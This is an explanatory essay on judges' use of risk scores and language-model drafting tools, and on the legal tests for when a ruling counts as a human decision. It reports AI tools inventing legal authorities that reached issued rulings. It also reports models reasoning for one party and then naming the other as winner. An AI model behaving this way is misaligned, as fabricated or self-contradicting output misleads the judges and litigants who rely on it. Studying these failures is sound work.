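On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score, and Angelova and colleagues give the same figure in the journal version. About 69% seemed to do worse than a random draw, but that estimate is much less precise, with a standard error of 14 points.

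The remaining 10% did better than the score. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues and were no more experienced. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, the only difference in background that stood out. Their use of facts outside the score set them apart. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and paid too little attention to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also detained more low-risk people after an unrelated defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's symbols, the better judges were adding U to the score, while the others were adding mostly ε.

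These judges had unusually little to add to the score. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. A judge who questions the defendant and hears both lawyers might gain useful information, or just more noise. The study shows that most of these judges would have done better to follow the score. It can't show whether seeing the score improved their decisions, because it includes no cases in which judges decided without it.

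### Can judges override often and still rely too much?

Field studies have repeatedly found that judges overrule machines, although critics worry that judges will defer to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Laboratory findings are similar. In one experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

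But an override rate can't show whether judges use risk scores well, because it doesn't show which recommendations were wrong. A judge who overrode 18 correct recommendations out of 100 and accepted every wrong one would look independent if judged by her override rate, but her overrides would have made her decisions worse.

Recommendations also influence judges who often reject them. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, even though judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. The Wisconsin judges were similar, rejecting 48% of the cash bail recommendations they saw and 11% of the signature bond recommendations.

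Whether judges are wrong to reject so many recommendations depends on how good the recommendations are. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have done better to follow the score's ranking, so the main problem there seems to be that they relied on it too little. In Wisconsin, the program was too harsh, and judges were often right to reject its recommendations of cash bail. Blind deference therefore does not seem to be the main danger with simple pretrial scores, although the people whom judges wrongly detain on a program's advice matter a great deal, even if they are few.

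### Conditions that nobody has tested well

Nearly all of this research comes from the United States and concerns a handful of tools. The only randomised trial took place in one county. Few studies follow the same judges for long. In Virginia, the scores' influence on judges shrank over time, which is a reason to doubt that judges grow more deferential, but this evidence covers only one tool in one state.

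The tools are simple and only moderately accurate. Judges might defer more to a program that was almost always right, but no field trial has tested this. Nor has any trial tested how workload affects judges' use of the scores, or whether judges learn when to trust them if they are told how their decisions turned out.

In all of these courts, the judge received the score as a short report about a person whose case she could look into herself. The findings may not apply to a judge who knows the case only through a program's output.

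## What changes when a language model reads the file or drafts the ruling?

A judge who receives a risk score still has to find the facts, choose the rule and write the reasons. A language model can draft all three at once. In Ortega's case, a draft might read: "The account statement shows a last payment on 12 March 2021. The complaint, filed on 10 February 2025, falls within the four-year period. The request is granted." This draft contains a finding of fact, an application of the rule and an outcome, and it looks like the rulings the judge signs every day.

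The draft treats the reversed fee as a payment and leaves out January, but a judge can't see from the draft that anything is missing. A judge who sees only a score of 4 at least knows how little she has learned about the defendant. Rejecting a draft ruling also takes more work than rejecting a score, because she has to read the file and write another ruling.

Judges are susceptible to anchoring, like other people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list controlled experiments in which anchors swayed professional judges, and a field study that found similar effects. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which rigged dice made sentencing decisions harsher or milder on identical facts. Martin argues in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment* that an AI draft is an especially tempting anchor because it looks like something a lawyer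 would write. The claim is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and a number rolled on dice is very different from a reasoned draft.

A direct test would give judges the same file and randomly assign them a draft that either grants or refuses the request. The difference between the two groups' rulings would measure the draft's influence. Some judges try to avoid that influence by deciding the case before a draft is written. Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in western Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has reached a decision.

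### The Los Angeles trial

The best evidence on language models that check legal files comes from the default judgment study in Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues found that the court should have refused 4% of the audited judgments and reduced 10%, and that 32% had smaller errors that the claimant should have had to correct in an amended complaint. Each year the court sends up to 30,000 default judgment requests to staff, and the researchers estimate that it may enter more than a thousand erroneous judgments.

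Their assistant selects its quotations before it writes a recommendation. In earlier research, this order led to fewer unsupported claims than writing and citing at the same time. The assistant also splits each legal requirement into smaller questions. For the time limit, the questions are whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, whether sworn evidence supports that date, and whether the claimant filed within four years of it. A "no" to any question means the file fails the requirement. Ortega's case depends on the second question, since the statement supports the March date only if a reversed fee counts as a payment.

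To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes, using a course they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly assigned each student to one of two rooms. Both groups used a website with the same checklist and links to the files, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotations. Each student received 12 files and had up to ten minutes for each. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. The analysis compares 204 file reviews from each group.

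On average, students with the assistant judged a requirement correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, an exact gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, which cuts a review of seven requirements from nearly six minutes to a little over four.

| Requirement | Defective files in 204 reviews | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
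|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the bank wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Every owner of the debt | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request no higher than the complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% |

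The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the time limit, the balance and the address. All three require a reviewer to search many pages for one fact, and it is quicker to check such a fact once someone else has found it than to find it.

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the differences could be due to chance. On the remaining one they were slightly less accurate, so their review must have introduced more errors than it corrected.

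### Which mistakes the students caught

To check for over-reliance, the researchers looked at the requirements the assistant got wrong and compared students who had seen its answer with students who had judged the same file alone. The assisted students caught most of the mistakes, but students working alone tended to get slightly more of these requirements right, which means the wrong answers misled some of the assisted students.

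Over-reliance occurred across the requirements, but only in a few reviews for each. The assistant was wrong about the time limit in roughly 27 of the 204 reviews, about the address in 22, and about the sworn declaration in only 4. These mistakes are too few to establish with confidence which requirement produced the most over-reliance. Accuracy rose overall because the assistant's correct answers helped more often than its wrong ones hurt.

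Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid files. On the time limit, the published rates imply that students alone caught 29 of the 32 defective files but also rejected about 42 valid ones. With the assistant, they caught 31 defective files and rejected about 23 valid ones.

The gain looks much smaller for defects that should have stopped a judgment altogether, as in Ortega's case. Students alone caught eight of these 11 defects, and students with the assistant caught nine. For requests that asked for too much money, the catch rate rose from 61% to 94%, but the researchers warn that this difference comes from only one or two cases. The catch rate for wrong addresses fell slightly, from 68% to 63%.

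Unlike the students, who raised false alarms, the Los Angeles court rarely refuses a request, even one with serious defects. A tool that mainly prevents false alarms would therefore do little for it. The students working alone were far better than the court at catching serious defects, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file. The court's standard procedure has no such checklist, and the researchers acknowledge that the list alone may have improved accuracy. A court could try a paper checklist first, at almost no cost.

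The assistant might also help court staff more than it helped the students, because staff usually have four minutes per file and so are less likely to find the January payment unaided. The trial can't show whether this is true, because the students were new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The students also used the assistant in a single four-hour session, which was too short for anyone to grow complacent or learn where it tends to fail. The model, GPT-4.1, is now old, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes, but they could be harder to notice. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study that should answer some of these questions.

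The researchers tested the assistant for bias by replacing the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that readers tend to associate with a particular race and gender. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring about names, but addresses and spending patterns could still reveal a defendant's race or gender.

The form of help may matter as much as the model. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or no help. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, where she may also notice text that isn't highlighted. The Los Angeles assistant's quotations and page links similarly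 direct the reader to the original, so its good results may not apply to a court that buys a summariser.

### A trial with sitting judges

More than 60% of the 112 American federal judges who answered a 2025 survey had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). But experiments with sitting judges are much rarer than those with students.

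In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report what they call the first large-scale field experiment on generative AI in a national justice system. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The largest group got the chatbot and six lectures on how to use it, the second got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third got only the general course.

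Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise.

The result is encouraging but larger than one might expect. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had received the chatbot and the lectures. If only those judges worked faster, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, though such judges logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. The estimate also covers only one year after the training began. Other courts should wait for a second study before they base plans on it.

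In the chat records, nearly 60% of judges' requests to the chatbot were for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already settled the conclusion or the text and wanted help producing it. In another fifth, judges asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. Training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving text they had already written and less for open legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent an answer.

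The effect on the quality of the rulings is less clear. Judges with JudgeGPT submitted rulings containing more text that a detection program classed as AI-generated. GPT compared rulings that each judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the chatbot and lectures, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. The pooled assessments of two Pakistani lawyers matched GPT's about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But a GPT model was grading prose that another GPT model may have helped to write, and language models are known to favour such text.

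None of these measures shows whether a judge would notice a false statement in a draft. Appeals are a weak substitute, because a party has to spot the error and afford a challenge. The researchers also will not know for years how many of the rulings higher courts reverse. The trial therefore supports the claim that trained judges can get through more cases with a language model, but it does not measure how carefully they read its drafts.

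### How models decide when they play the judge

A draft ruling will reflect whatever influences the model that writes it. Several researchers have studied these influences by having a model decide cases without human review.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. Unlike those judges, GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not influenced by sympathy for the defendant, much like law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran call it a "formalist judge". They tried to prompt it to act more like a human judge but failed.

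A draft from such a model might help a judge whose sympathies influence her more than she realises, because it would put the precedent in front of her. But the experiment can't show which of the two decided better, since the right weight for a weak precedent is itself open to argument. GPT-4o may also have read about the original study during training. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner argued that language models were unlikely to replace human judges any time soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

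A judge should be open to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how well models do this, using 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Suttle and Lillis then gave pairs of opposing arguments to 20 model judges, some of which were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time.

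Each advocate argued for sides chosen at random, so the merits of the cases should even out. If one advocate still wins more often than another, the judge is responding to the quality of the argument. For any pair of advocates,

persuadability = difference between their numbers of wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate makes no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always wins.

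Every judge model was persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the advocates were most unevenly matched, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were generally harder to persuade than the large models whose weights anyone can download.

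A low score can be a bad sign. A model that chose at random would score 0, as would one that always chose the first argument. Suttle and Lillis found signs that some models scored low because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. They also noticed that a model occasionally reasoned in favour of one party and then named the other as the winner. If that happened in a draft ruling, a judge who read only the last line would sign a result that the reasons contradict.

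These cases were deliberately hard, and advocacy should matter less when a question has a clear answer. But in a default case like Ortega's, only one side has made any argument.

Language models may also share some of the biases that courts hope to reduce. Liu tested five models with short invented cases. In one, an employer had discriminated against its workers, and only the company's prestige varied. The models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much against the prestigious company, while research on human awards found a threefold difference. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it affected people. But most of the models raised their opinion of a woman's character more than people do after learning that she was the victim of a minor harm.

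The inconsistency is more troubling than the averages. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million. The study is small, with a target of ten valid answers per question, and its human figures come from other experiments, so the comparisons with people are rough. But a judge who receives one draft doesn't see the other sums the model might have produced, and the first sum she reads could anchor her own figure.

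Models have also done better at answering legal questions than at writing rulings. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the part that required writing a ruling. They invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly. One of the three was GPT-4.1, which the Los Angeles assistant uses. GPT-4.1 does much better when software splits a narrow task into small questions and checks each quotation than when it must write a whole ruling.

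Karp and colleagues also had language models grade the written answers, and the models' grades often differed from the official examiners' grades. A court therefore can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

### Errors that reached issued rulings

In 2025 two American federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to help draft orders that were issued with mistakes, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. According to The Prompt's *AI in the Courtroom*, the judges were Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey and Henry T. Wingate of Mississippi, and the orders cited nonexistent cases, misdescribed the plaintiffs' claims and included false quotations. Both judges corrected the record, and Neals banned generative AI from his chambers.

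In both courts, staff used the program, nobody checked its output adequately, and the order went out with the judge's authority. Normally, the clerk checks a draft while preparing it, and the judge checks it again when she reads it. If the clerk gets the text from a model and doesn't verify it, the judge may think she is doing the second check when she is doing the first. She also has reason to read quickly, because this clerk's past drafts have been sound.

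AI's role in a Quebec case from March 2026 is less certain. The newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Superior Court judge's decision contained references to fictitious cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) states as fact that the judge used AI to write it. National Magazine writes that the reasons appear to contain such citations and that nobody has definitively established whether AI was responsible. This more cautious account is safer, and it leaves open who drafted the passage and whether anyone checked it. Quebec's courts have since adopted guidelines that forbid judges from using generative AI to draft their reasons.

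More is known about Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator in the same province. Arbitrators are private adjudicators whose awards bind the parties. In August 2025 Jeanniot decided a healthcare dispute in an award that relied on numerous authorities invented by an AI tool, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The court found that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). Unlike the American judges, Jeanniot got the false authorities from the tool himself, so the failure to check them was his own.

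All of these cases came to light at least partly through citations to things that do not exist. These are the easiest AI errors to find, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. Lee points out that Quebec judges need not disclose their use of AI, so a citation that doesn't check out is the only reliable sign a losing party has. A database search would not expose a ruling that wrongly dated Ortega's last payment to March, because that error involves no citation.

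## When does the law treat a decision as a person's?

The Quebec court that annulled Michel Jeanniot's award found that he had handed over part of his power to decide. The invented authorities made that easy to see, but it is harder to see when a judge signs a machine's draft that contains nothing fictitious. Several legal systems have a test that could settle such a case, although most developed it for purposes other than judging.

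Suppose a program drafts a ruling in Harrow's favour that gives 12 March 2021 as the date of Ortega's last payment. The judge is free to reject the draft, but she reads it for three minutes and signs it without opening the card statement. According to the court's logs, she and her colleagues sign 96% of such drafts unchanged. Whether the ruling counts as her own would depend on whether she sat in Frankfurt, London, Sydney or Bogotá.

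### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The GDPR applies to courts, although data protection authorities cannot supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. A separate directive has a similar rule for criminal matters.

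Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision can be "solely" automated even if a person takes part. To fall outside Article 22, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it, and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. If any human involvement were enough, anyone could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click "approve".

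The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies these scores to banks. The company assumes a person will behave like others with similar characteristics.

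A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

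The Court took the article's three conditions in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The third condition was a significant effect on OQ, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied for a loan, a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role in granting credit, producing it was itself an automated decision.

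The Court was also worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, a gap in protection would leave OQ unable to exercise the right to information. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, because it would have made no decision. The bank would have made the decision but could not explain the score, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the Court's reading, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody complains.

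This reasoning matters for courts because a program's output can count as the decision even though a person acts after it. How far it extends is less certain. The case involved three parties, and the gap arose because one company produced the score and another used it. A court that runs its own drafting program can explain both the draft and the ruling, at least if its supplier doesn't also claim trade secrecy.

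The Court's evidence of a determining role was also an agreement rate, which can be high even when a program has little influence, as happened with signature bonds in the Wisconsin trial. A bank, for example, might refuse most people with low scores because their incomes are also low. The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned only low scores, so it would not establish that a high score decides anything. Similarly, a drafting program could determine the result when it proposes to grant a request but have little effect when it proposes to refuse.

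Under Article 22, a legislature can authorise automated rulings if it adds safeguards, such as a right to have a person review the case. Where Article 22 applies, the main question for a ruling such as an automated payment order is whether the statute authorising it provides enough protection.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new text would instead describe when such decisions are allowed, and would specify that one can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the change can take effect. It would make automated lending easier but would do little for courts, which don't decide cases under contracts with the parties. The phrase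 "based solely on automated processing" would stay, so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* would probably still apply.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision counts as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate, for example, a person's finances, reliability or behaviour).

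The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026 and, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, do not apply to earlier decisions. Courts have therefore had little time to interpret them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the change, together with looser rules on reusing personal data, as the largest departure from EU data protection law since Brexit.

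The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, such a decision is now generally lawful if the organisation tells the person about it and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

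The Secretary of State may also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Regulations could bring some certainty, for example by providing that signing a batch of drafts without opening them is never meaningful involvement. But a minister could also use the power to declare a brief check sufficient. And because governments are often parties in court, it would be awkward for a minister to define when a judge has been meaningfully involved in her own ruling.

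Without such regulations, "meaningful" is undefined, and the one factor the Act names, the extent of profiling, may not help much with a case like Ortega's. A program that counts four years from a payment does hardly any profiling, while one that scores Ortega's reliability would do a lot, even if the judge examined the score far more carefully than the date.

Section 80 also lets the police and other law enforcement bodies skip the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the automated decision may already have taken effect by then.

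For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If this test applied to a judge who could reject a draft, her decisions would not be entirely automated even if she never rejected one. The ordinary test would require finding out what she did before she accepted the draft.

### A mental process of reaching a conclusion

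In 2018, Australian judges had to decide whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An officer named Celantano spoke to both men and then typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out.

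In the letter, the office told Pintarich that it would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015. That was about A$318,000 less than he owed. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that most of the interest was still due. Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax itself. He had not decided anything about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

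If the letter contained a decision to cancel the interest, the office could not decide the matter again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that Pintarich had read the letter in its natural sense, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they reasoned that a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of it. The letter did not meet the first requirement because nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed.

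The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and make it harder for people to rely on official letters, but they thought such cases would be rare.

The third judge, Kerr, doubted they would be. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision was becoming "an artefact of the past", since Australian agencies already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have looked at whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, got it back from a typist with a mistake in it and signed it without checking, nobody would doubt it was a decision. Kerr thought using a template should make no difference. He also warned that officials could otherwise disown a decision by pointing to what had been in their minds.

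Kerr's view seems better for people who receive official letters, because they can read the letter but cannot know what the officer was thinking. Pintarich had relied on such a letter to borrow a large sum. But Kerr's approach does not require a human to have thought about anything. It protects people who want to hold an agency to a machine's answer, while someone like Ortega, who would want to escape one, would have only the usual rights to appeal.

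The majority's test would not help Ortega much either. It distinguishes officials who reached a conclusion from those who did not, and a judge who agrees with a draft after three minutes has reached one, however she got there. The result might be different if a court applied the test to each step towards the ruling. Celantano had thought about the payment deadline but not about the interest, and the majority treated the interest as a separate matter that needed its own conclusion. Ortega's lawyer could argue that her judge had also thought about granting the request but not about the date of the last payment. The argument would probably fail, because the date is one step towards a single ruling and nobody had asked for a separate decision on it.

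*Pintarich* concerned a tax official's power under a particular statute, and the majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue. If that description applied to courts, an order that the judge had not read would not be a decision, and the parties could never be sure that an order was a decision without evidence about the judge's state of mind. Kerr assumed that a court's order is a decision even when it doesn't express what the judge intended.

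### Who decided first, the judge or the program?

In January 2023 a Colombian judge ruled on whether a health insurer could charge fees for treating a four-year-old boy with autism. The boy's mother had used the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and had won in a lower court in December 2022. The judge upheld that court's decision. In his ruling he said he had asked ChatGPT questions about the case, and he quoted its answers.

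In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a judge or an AI system had issued the ruling, and whether the reasons were real or the product of invented material and bias. The Court found that the judge had made the decision. He had first identified the position he would take, then the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and had then concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He used ChatGPT only after that. He told the Court the same thing in a statement, and had written in the ruling that he wanted to save drafting time and had checked the answers.

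The ruling was therefore valid, although the Corte Constitucional called the judge's use of ChatGPT improper. A judge can use a program badly and still be the author of the ruling. The court objected that this judge had not been fully transparent about the tool or fully met his responsibility to verify its information, but he had respected privacy by not entering anyone's personal data.

The Court also limited what judges may ask a general tool that nobody has specifically authorised for Colombian legal work. A judge who takes precautions may ask descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, but may not ask how to resolve the case. This distinction is hard to apply because choosing which facts to describe already involves a view of the law. For example, "When was the last payment?" sounds descriptive, but the answer decides Ortega's case.

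Of all these tests, the order of events fits the research on anchoring best. A draft can't have led a judge to a conclusion she had already reached, although it may still make her less likely to change her mind. But the order is hard to prove. The Corte Constitucional inferred the order of the judge's thoughts from the order of his paragraphs and from his account, and a judge who asks ChatGPT first can still write the paragraphs in that order afterwards. The judge's account was plausible here because he was upholding another judge's result. In a closer case, time stamps from the program and from the judge's notes would be better evidence.

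Sometimes the case file shows when a decision was drafted. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports on a criminal case in which a draft conviction with signs of AI use was in the file before the trial debate had ended. Colombia's Supreme Court found that generative AI had been used to structure the analysis of the evidence, and it protected the defendant's right to due process. According to the article, the court held that AI may not replace a judge's own assessment of the evidence or draft decisions that imply conclusions about guilt. A conviction drafted before the arguments are over would be objectionable whoever wrote it, so the case doesn't show how the court would treat an AI draft written after they ended.

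### Judicial power belongs to judges

Article 92 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". The drafters wrote it in 1949 with other branches of government in mind. In its best-known application, in June 1967, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules that let tax offices impose criminal penalties for tax offences. The Court held that only judges may impose such penalties, even for minor offences and even if the accused can take the matter to a court afterwards.

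That reasoning would seem to rule out letting a program issue criminal penalties that stand unless the defendant objects. German payment orders use the same arrangement, but only for civil debts that nobody has disputed.

Article 92 specifies who must hold judicial power but not how much of the work that person must do, so it is much less helpful once a judge is involved. German criminal courts have long used the penal order, a written conviction for less serious offences. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, the prosecutor applies for a specific penalty, and the judge issues the order without a trial unless she has doubts. The defendant can then object and get a hearing. If the constitution permits a judge to sign what a prosecutor has proposed, it is hard to see why a program's draft would be unconstitutional merely because the judge did not write it.

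Nink tries to fill this gap by requiring that judges not adopt suggestions automatically, but it is again hard to find out whether a particular judge has done so. Article 92 does offer stronger protection than Article 22 of the GDPR. An ordinary statute can authorise automated decisions under Article 22, but only a constitutional amendment could take the power to judge away from Germany's judges.

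### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the program rather than the ruling. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems. One listed category covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The Los Angeles assistant and a program that drafts whole rulings would both fall into this category if a European court used them.

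A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing a decision's outcome. The Act gives four ways to qualify for this exemption.

| The system is intended to | Court tool that might qualify |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Software that sorts incoming filings by type |
| Improve the result of finished human work | A program that polishes the wording of a judge's own text |
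| Detect departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Some sentencing warnings |
| Prepare for an assessment | Indexing, search or translation of the file |

None of these is available to a system that profiles people. Purely administrative tools, such as Estonia's program for removing names from rulings, are outside the high-risk category.

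The exception for preparatory tasks will be the most contentious for courts. A supplier could call a summariser preparatory because the judge makes her assessment later, even though a summary of Harrow's file that leaves out the January payment would decide the case. Whether a summariser qualifies should therefore depend on its influence on outcomes, not on how early it runs, and the Act's general condition supports that reading. The supplier is the first to assess whether the exception applies and must document that assessment, so courts may be buying tools that their makers have already classified as harmless.

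The classification also depends on the supplier's intended purpose for the system. General chatbots are not made for judges, so a judge who asks one about a pending case may be using it for a high-risk purpose without any of the protections required of a purpose-built tool. The Act treats someone who changes a general system's intended purpose in this way as its supplier, with the supplier's duties, but this rule is poorly suited to an individual judge who subscribes to a chatbot.

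Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Judges-in-the-loop?* questions whether judges can provide this oversight alone.

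Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a court could comply with it in full and still have a judge who signs everything. The only passage in the Act that directly addresses the judge's decision is recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It states that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no separate duty that Ortega could enforce.

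The duties for high-risk court tools are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed categories, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law is separate from the similarly named proposal to rewrite Article 22.

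### Three minutes under each test

The tests mostly lead to the same result in clear cases, but they lead to different results for Ortega's judge, who read the draft and had the power to reject it but checked nothing. The table compares her with a judge who signs a batch of drafts without opening them, and with one who decides from the file and only then has a program write up the ruling. Most of the results are predictions, because the cases above concerned lenders, officials and one unusual *tutela*.

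| Test | Reads the draft for three minutes and signs | Signs without reading | Decides first, program writes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as read in *SCHUFA* | Perhaps the program's decision | The program's | The judge's |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Uncertain | The program's | The judge's |
| *Pintarich*, majority | The judge's | Perhaps no decision at all | The judge's |
| *Pintarich*, dissent | A decision | A decision | A decision |
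| T-323 | Probably not the judge's | Not the judge's | The judge's |
| Article 92 | Probably the judge's | Doubtful | The judge's |

The table omits the AI Act because every column would have the same entry, that the drafting tool is high-risk unless an exception applies. Three minutes per draft might be evidence that the court has arranged oversight badly, but it would not change the status of Ortega's ruling.

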